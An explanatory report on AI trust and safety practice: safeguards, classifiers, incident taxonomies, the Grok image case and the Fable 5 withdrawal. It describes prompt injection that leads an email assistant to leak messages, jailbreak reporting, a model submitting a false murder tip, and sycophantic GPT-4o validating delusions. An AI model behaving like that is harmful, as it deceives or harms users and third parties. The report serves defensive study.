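# How AI developers handle harmful outputs: classifying incidents, responding to them and correcting the model

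## What an AI developer's trust and safety team does and what counts as an incident

Companies that offer AI models to the public employ trust and safety teams to keep the models from causing harm and people from misusing them. Each team writes a usage policy, which sets out what users may do with the model. It also looks for conversations and outputs that break the policy, acts on what it finds, and responds to incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system's output, use or malfunction caused or nearly caused harm, and which needs a coordinated response. Much of this work resembles content moderation on social media. The main difference is that the company's own product generates the harmful material, so the company can try to change the product as well as remove the material.

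### The safeguards between a request and a harmful output

On 28 December 2025 the chatbot Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, generated and shared an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing after a user asked for it. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* quoted a message on Grok's account that put the girls' ages at 12 to 16 and expressed regret. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that Grok generated this message at a user's request and that xAI did not post it, so the message is poor evidence of what xAI knew or did. CBS received the reply "Legacy Media Lies" when it asked xAI for comment.

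A developer can stop an output like this in four places: the model's training, its standing instructions, the separate filters around it, and the user's account.

In pre-training, the model picks up patterns from a very large body of material. OpenAI filters child sexual abuse material out of that body, according to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Fine-tuning then shapes how the model responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The model first trains on ideal responses written by humans or existing models (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, it then produces responses to prompts, the developer's scoring system rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether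 an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave.

This process makes a model likely to refuse a request but does not guarantee it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the tendency to refuse can fade in long conversations. ChatGPT may point a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent and, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI has since added summaries of safety-relevant context to such conversations, and in its own tests of one model it measured a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to make nude images but complied with requests to put the people in photographs into revealing clothes. Its refusals did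 not cover the December image, and outsiders cannot tell whether training or some other safeguard determined what it refused.

The system prompt is the instructions that a developer, or a business building on the developer's model, places before the user's conversation. Changing it requires no retraining. Grok's system prompt is public, and Tech Policy Press drew attention to a line on image generation which says that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that a person is underage. The line is defensible as a remark about English, but as an instruction to an image generator it favours the permissive reading in the cases where a mistake is most serious. Nobody outside xAI can show that it caused this particular image. Instructions can also make a model's behaviour stricter, even during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when the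 company's filters flag a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, its systems can add instructions to the system prompt of its model, Claude, to steer the response.

Those filters are classifiers, separate models that label inputs or outputs as allowed or violating. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each for a specific type of harm. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the response. To detect child abuse imagery, Anthropic also computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each image that users upload to its own products and compares it with databases of known material. Hash matching could not have caught the Grok image, because a newly generated picture is not in any database. Catching it would have required a classifier that assesses what a picture shows.

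Classifiers can misjudge content or be switched off. OpenAI found cases in which ChatGPT displayed content that it should have blocked, usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on a risk report that Anthropic released in August 2026, describes an eleven-month gap in filtering.

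The remaining safeguard is account enforcement, which usually comes after a violation. Anthropic issues warnings and, in severe cases, terminates accounts. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to detect new ones, and the user can appeal. The person who requested the Grok image also reportedly lost access (Malwarebytes, 2026).

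That suspension did not stop other users from making the same kind of request. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, about 23,000 of them likely depicting minors. That averages more than 10,000 an hour, whereas an analysis cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* found at most 6,700 an hour over one day in late December. The two counts probably use different definitions of "sexualised", and neither is precise. By either count the flaw was general, and X first restricted image editing to paying users and eventually blocked, worldwide, edits that showed real people in revealing clothing.

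### Who does the work

Anthropic's trust and safety team, Safeguards, includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team drafts the usage policy and asks outside experts in fields such as terrorism and child safety to look for gaps in it. Before the 2024 US election, for instance, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to learn when Claude might give outdated voting information, then added a banner that directed users to an authoritative source. It also measures how common particular harms are across Claude's traffic and watches hacker forums and messaging platforms for people planning abuse. When it finds a harmful pattern, it works with the fine-tuning teams, who can adjust the system prompt or update the reward models that score Claude's outputs during training.

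Google has staff for situations that ordinary procedures cannot handle. Jolanda Kumakaw manages Strategic Command within the company's Trust and Safety organisation, and her slides, *Expect the unexpected*, describe these staff as "parachuting into chaos" to coordinate teams that do not normally work together.

OpenAI divides the work among several groups. Its job advertisements describe what these groups are meant to do more concretely than its policy statements do, but give little evidence of how well they do it. OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* advertises a post on a team that covers urgent cases around the clock. Its analysts manage incidents and report trends from their cases to the people responsible for policy, model behaviour and detection. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* advertises a post in Intelligence and Investigations, which concentrates on deliberate abuse,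 especially new types that existing tools miss. That post covers violence and terrorism and asks for at least twelve years of relevant experience in fields such as police investigation, threat assessment or social work. Another team, User Safety and Risk Operations, handles risks that have no settled process yet, according to OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations*.

### What counts as an incident

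Sean McGregor runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection that had gathered 6,173 reports over eight years by the spring of 2026. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) explains the choice of the word "incident" over other terms: "accidents" and "malfunctions" leave out intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" do not describe events, and "recalls" and "crashes" are too specific.

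McGregor was speaking at a workshop held by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, on 14 May 2026 to work out how existing incident response guidance should change for AI. Two NIST staff members, Raunak and Cihon (2026), opened it with working definitions, given in *AI Incident Management*, of attacks on AI and what they call AI-induced incidents. In an attack on AI, someone without lawful authority endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems connected with it, or of the information on them. Examples include stealing a model and poisoning its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without any such compromise.

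AI-induced incidents are in turn either misuse or malfunction, depending on whether anyone intended the harm. Misuse is harm that a user sets out to cause with the model's help, such as when a state-backed group runs hacking operations through several accounts. Malfunction is harmful behaviour that no one intended. The NIST slides give hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the encouragement of delusions as examples. Under this scheme, the Grok image was misuse because the user wanted it, even though weak safeguards made it easy to produce.

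A clear malfunction came to light in October 2026. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website's records had marked the tip as spam and that it never reached the police. NIST's definition of an attack includes near misses, because it covers events that "imminently" endanger a system, but its definition of an AI-induced incident requires that harm has occurred. Read literally, the second definition might exclude the Philadelphia tip. A developer that wants to learn from failures before they hurt anyone needs a definition that includes near misses.

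In Google's scheme, Kumakaw distinguishes three groups: cybersecurity incidents, which can affect any product; AI incidents, which concern what a model produces and the logic behind it; and AI-connected cyber incidents, in which AI multiplies a traditional threat. The two schemes classify prompt injection differently. In this technique, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an assistant with access to someone's inbox might forward private messages to a stranger. Raunak and Cihon list prompt injection as an attack on AI, because the attacker has subverted the AI system. Kumakaw lists it among AI-connected cyber incidents, alongside automated phishing, in which a criminal uses an AI system without subverting it.

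Both placements are reasonable, because in a prompt injection the attacker both attacks the model and uses it. In another NIST presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) tries to account for this by sorting incidents according to AI's role, which can be victim, deceiver or force-multiplier. Nelson notes that the deceiver role falls outside the working definition of a cybersecurity incident. McGregor instead counts an event as a security incident if a hosted model serves a request that its developer does not allow. By that test, the Grok image would be a security incident rather than misuse, provided that xAI's rules forbade it.

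The choice of label has practical effects. NIST plans separate guidance for the two halves of its scheme, and the label helps determine whether a company's security engineers or its trust and safety staff take charge. An email assistant that leaks messages needs attention from both teams, so a rigid scheme could send the case to people who can handle only part of it.

### Moderation cases, software faults and incidents

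Most of what a trust and safety team handles never becomes an incident. In an ordinary moderation case, a reviewer looks at one flagged conversation or account in context and decides whether it breaks the policy, needs escalation or can be dismissed. Closing the case resolves the problem. An incident, however, often has one cause that produces many outputs, so dealing with any single output leaves the cause in place. The Grok images are one example. Another is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI had to withdraw the update because reviewing individual conversations would not have corrected the model's behavior. Microsoft, writing for security staff, warns that a gap in a safety classifier can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

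A conventional software fault is easier to pin down than a harmful output from a language model. The same input produces the same bad result, an engineer finds the defective code, and a rerun shows whether the repair worked. A language model normally selects its words partly at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer on one try and not on the next. If a prompt draws a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, a single retest will come out clean 99% of the time even if nobody has fixed anything. There may also be no single defect to find, since the behaviour can arise from a combination of training data, fine-tuning and the user's own context. Microsoft advises acting without waiting for certainty about the cause.

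### The response cycle and the evidence for it

Incident response follows a fairly stable order. The team detects a problem, works out what kind it is and how severe, and contains it, limiting further harm before anyone knows the cause. It then looks for the cause, corrects the model or the safeguards around it, tests the correction and keeps monitoring. Under Microsoft's timeline, the team blocks known bad inputs and restricts access within the first hour, then extends these measures to thousands of related items over the next 24 hours. Repairing the source of the problem takes longer. The team may also report to the authorities during this process. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, treats reporting as separate from incident response and cautions governments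 against assuming that a duty to report creates an ability to respond.

Developers publish few of the internal playbooks that put this cycle into practice. Outsiders have to work from company statements about safeguards, accounts of particular failures, staff slides, job advertisements, enforcement figures, press reports and court filings. Company statements give the most detail about how the safeguards are meant to work, but are the least likely to discuss at length how often they fail. Court filings can reveal internal figures that a company had not volunteered, but each side chooses which ones to cite. The lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, shows how different those choices can be. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages as self-harm content. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more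 than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both numbers may well be right, but outsiders can't tell from them what staff did, if anything, after the system flagged the messages.

The public record probably also overrepresents misuse. Developers readily describe the people they have caught. In a February 2026 threat report, for example, OpenAI described banning an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement who was planning covert influence operations. Malfunctions are more awkward to disclose because a company's record of its own product's failures can become evidence in a product liability case, a problem McGregor highlights. Yet malfunctions were far more common than misuse in an older sample. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported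 AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. That sample predates ChatGPT and may not reflect the present mix. Some developers now disclose malfunctions, as Anthropic did with the false murder tip, though the Philadelphia police first heard about it from the company more than eleven weeks after the model sent it.

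## Finding harmful outputs among millions of conversations

By September 2026, more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Human reviewers can read only a tiny fraction of users' conversations, so software has to choose which ones they see. Developers also hear of problems from users, outside researchers and journalists, sometimes before their own systems flag them.

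### Classifiers and image matching

Classifiers run during a conversation, so they can block an output before the user sees it. They also have to be cheap, because Anthropic's process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One way to save money is to run two classifiers in sequence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such a system for Google's Gemini models. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity and gives each input a score. Inputs that score below a lower threshold count as harmless, those above an upper threshold count as harmful, and only those in between go to a more expensive language model. Setting the thresholds further apart sends more doubtful cases to the better model but costs more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar system for Claude, in which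 the second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

Classifiers make some mistakes systematically. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's classifiers with a Claude model that rated how concerning conversations were. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. But the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, possibly because CVs are full of personal details and the usage policy bans tracking people. They also flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes. Claude may have refused some of the requests the classifiers missed. The comparison also cannot reveal mistakes that the classifiers and the scoring model share.

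Borderline cases are harder to catch than blatant ones. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, a classifier caught 20 of 21 transcripts that showed clearly serious misbehaviour by the model, but only 69% of a wider set of 63 borderline cases.

OpenAI uses hash matching to detect child sexual abuse material, but this method misses new images. It also uses Safer, a classifier from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity.

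### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the harm it detects is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a classifier flags 95% of the harmful conversations (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It would flag 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so under 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless conversations.

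A second, slower model can check what the first one flagged. If it keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 200 harmless conversations remain, so about 30% of the remaining flags are correct. Reviewers then have fewer than 300 conversations to read instead of more than 10,000. But the two stages together miss 14 or 15 of the 100 harmful conversations, whereas the first alone missed five. The example is also somewhat optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach the second model are the ones the first misclassified. If one model mistakes a Dungeons & Dragons fight for real violence, another may well do the same.

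Systems with measured false alarm rates below 1% can still have this problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. If every extra refusal was a mistake, the same rate would produce about 3,800 false alarms in the example, and about 2.4% of flags would be correct.

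How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens when a classifier flags an output. If the output is blocked, each false alarm denies an answer to someone with a legitimate question. If the conversation is only sent to a reviewer, the user may notice nothing, but an employee reads a private conversation for no good reason.

### Estimating how common a problem is

Harmful conversations are also hard to count because they are rare. A developer that counted every flag from the first classifier as a harmful conversation would report a rate of about 1%, a hundred times the true figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

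That October 2025 post gave OpenAI's estimates of the share of users who showed signs of each of three problems. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 that August. The last column below multiplies these shares by the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at the time.

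| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%* | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

*The message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

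Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The rows also describe the user's state, not the quality of the reply, so someone who mentions a suicide plan is counted the same way whether the answer is good or dangerous. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range is compatible with the 0.07%, because being prone to delusions is much more common than showing signs of psychosis to a chatbot in a given week. But it suggests that more people could be vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them than the weekly figure implies.

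OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported 900 million weekly users that February but gave no new prevalence estimates. If the October 2025 shares still held at one billion users, 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the shares have changed.

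### From a flag to a decision

In April 2026, OpenAI described how it reviews conversations and accounts that its systems flag. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. This context matters because a novelist and someone planning an attack can type the same sentence. The reviewer dismisses the case, acts on a violation or escalates the case. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate in more depth and assess the risk against structured criteria. In a few cases, OpenAI then contacts the police.

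OpenAI's account omits the number of reviewers and how long flagged conversations wait for review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the review team as tiny and unable to keep up. A backlog builds easily when most flags are wrong, and in the example, 70% of the queued conversations are harmless even after the second filter.

OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager with a linked account when its software and reviewers both detect possible signs of acute distress. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported on an outside study that found these alerts had failed. An alert can fail because the software never flags the conversation or because the review comes too late, and these problems need different fixes.

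More reviewers would shorten the queue, but they would also read more private conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people already read ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. That work is separate from safety review, but users may not distinguish between the two.

### Grouping conversations to find patterns

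Reviewers who look at one conversation at a time can miss abuse that is spread over many accounts. Anthropic built Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, to group similar conversations without people having to read them. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of its topic or of the task the user set. Software records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
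2. Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It places a set number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
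4. Clio arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings, which analysts can browse as a map or a tree.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To protect privacy in general research, Clio instructs its models to leave out private details, discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and uses a final model to remove any cluster summary that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size.

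When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. Enforcement requires these changes because Anthropic has to identify an account before banning it, but they also mean that the privacy findings for ordinary Clio runs do not apply to safety investigations.

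One safety run of Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio at two times when it did not know what kinds of abuse to expect: after it first let Claude operate a computer, in October 2024, and before that year's US election. Clio looks for patterns across conversations, so it is much less useful for finding a single extreme case.

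### Summarising what one account does

Hierarchical summarisation can be used to find patterns within a single account. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a click farm, a scheme that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A request to click a button on a web page could come from someone testing the page, and a classifier given only that request cannot distinguish testing from fraud. Thousands of such requests from one account are more suspicious.

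The method first uses a model to summarise each exchange in a few hundred tokens. An exchange may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary records what the user wanted and any effects outside the conversation. Because the summaries are short, a model can then read hundreds of them together. It writes a report on how the account uses Claude, assigns possible harms to a tier, and cites the exchanges that support its conclusions. The tier helps determine which reports people read. A reviewer who agrees that a report indicates a violation then checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, in case the report relied on a few misleading examples.

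Anthropic staff compared the individual summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. The account-level reports are harder to grade because they make broader inferences. They can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not mention them. Soon after the launch, the worst behaviour that Sumers and colleagues found, apart from people testing the safeguards, was a small amount of advertising spam. They expected new kinds of abuse as Claude became better at using computers.

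Threat intelligence starts with what is already known about attackers. Anthropic compares signs of abuse, such as a sudden rise in an account's activity, with normal use and checks them against outside sources such as industry reports. This helps with organised misuse but is unlikely to find a malfunction such as Claude encouraging a person's delusion, because that person may behave like any other regular user.

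### Conversations that look harmless in isolation

A request that seems ordinary can mean something else if the same person discussed suicide in an earlier chat. To account for this, OpenAI has a model write summaries of safety-relevant context that carry over into later chats. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the model writes them only in rare, high-risk situations, and the company keeps them for a limited time. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations, so some presumably contain errors. For now they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a delusion that develops over weeks could go unrecorded.

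Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their conversations after processing them. A classifier can still check these conversations as they happen, but investigators cannot return to them when they learn about a new kind of harm. Clio leaves out certain accounts with such agreements, even in safety investigations. Zero data retention may be spreading to the most capable models. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026), a log of changes to company documents, lists an OpenAI post from 19 August 2026 titled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models".

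### Harms that nobody is looking for

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but that the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

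This seems to conflict with the report that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages. Both can be true if software labelled the messages but no process sent them to a reviewer, in which case a better classifier would not have helped.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Journalists can find harms that a company has no category for, but usually only after the damage is done, and their cases cannot show how common a problem is. Families may not know enough to report anything earlier. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, so none of them could have alerted OpenAI before she died.

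Developers can find unlisted harms by looking at how users react. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to search past conversations for users whose mood got worse, work out whether ChatGPT had caused it, and group the failures they found. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the fault became clear only when the user complained about losing data.

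The method covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also works least well when the user likes the harmful behaviour. Test users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, and someone who enjoys having a delusion confirmed may show no drop in mood.

### Reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can test for harms without waiting for a user to suffer them. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in mental health crises and 77 versions of AI models, and published the results in August 2026. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with roleplay and creative writing about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real use to make the simulations more realistic.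 Tests can also focus on one product. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas.

Researchers without such contacts may struggle to get a developer's attention. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) examined how developers receive reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay people for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their findings by criteria they cannot see. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.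 Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which give no acknowledgement and no way to track a report. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, the only response was automated.

Both authors work in AI safety research and have reported flaws themselves, so they have a stake in how companies treat people who do. They accept that some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before a fix would help attackers. They object to non-disclosure agreements that last indefinitely and may prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks is more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once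 they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive reports and pass them to every affected developer. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws. It sends the reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988, but developers do not have to take part.

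## Classifying an incident and rating its severity

After finding a harmful output, a team has to decide what kind of harm it involves and how serious it is. The kind of harm determines which specialists handle the incident and which rules apply, while severity determines how fast and how widely the company responds. The team has to assess the two separately because incidents of the same kind can differ greatly in severity. In a fraud case, for example, the victim might lose five dollars or a house.

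Anthropic separates the two questions even in automated review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. Claude records the kind of harm and, separately, a priority score for human review, along with whether it refused and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, the technique flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. As in the Clio comparison, harms that both models overlook do not count as misses. A priority score also covers only one conversation, whereas the severity of an incident depends on how many other conversations went wrong in the same way.

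### Kinds of harm

Anthropic's Safeguards team uses its Unified Harm Framework to consider harms along five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy, meaning people's freedom to make their own decisions. The team uses the framework, together with the likelihood and scale of misuse, when it writes policies and enforcement procedures. Anthropic says in *Building safeguards for Claude* that the framework is not a formal grading system.

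The dimensions describe consequences, so one incident can involve several. A romance scam costs its victims money and also humiliates them. The Grok image of two young girls could cause them psychological harm, and it took away their control over how others saw them. Reviewers can use the framework to look beyond the most obvious consequence, but it has no method for comparing severe distress in one person with small financial losses for a thousand people.

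Some fields need finer categories. In cybersecurity, an attacker and a defender may make the same request, so Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system to test its security, are part of a security professional's ordinary work, but Anthropic blocks them too until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Many of these requests get through, but the classifiers block a large fraction as a "safety margin", so that a more dangerous request is less likely to slip past. Benign uses, such as debugging, should normally go through.

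Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends that companies add AI-specific incident categories, because responders otherwise file unfamiliar incidents under a generic heading and lose information about how serious they are. Microsoft also warns that a longer list makes sorting harder and causes confusion if staff training does not keep up.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

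In June 2026 the lack of an agreed measure of severity helped turn one report about a model into a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls were the government's first use of such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

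The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic was describing how widely the technique worked, and the administration was describing how reliable its source was, but neither indicated how much an attacker would gain.

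It was unclear whether the technique was a jailbreak. *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who said she was the only outside expert to have read the research. She said the researchers had simply typed "Fix this code". That is an ordinary request from a programmer, but a model that fixes a flaw also reveals where it is.

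Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only reached into the safety margin. The results came too late to inform the order. They are good evidence that attackers gained little, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

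The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Users had lost access to the model for nearly three weeks because of a technique that its developer considered minor.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers cannot treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because there are too many. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for ranking jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

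The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The level depends on scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
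| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

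Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a cybersecurity expert or only a novice, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker must know about prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting but then produces an expert-level exploit would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find those two.

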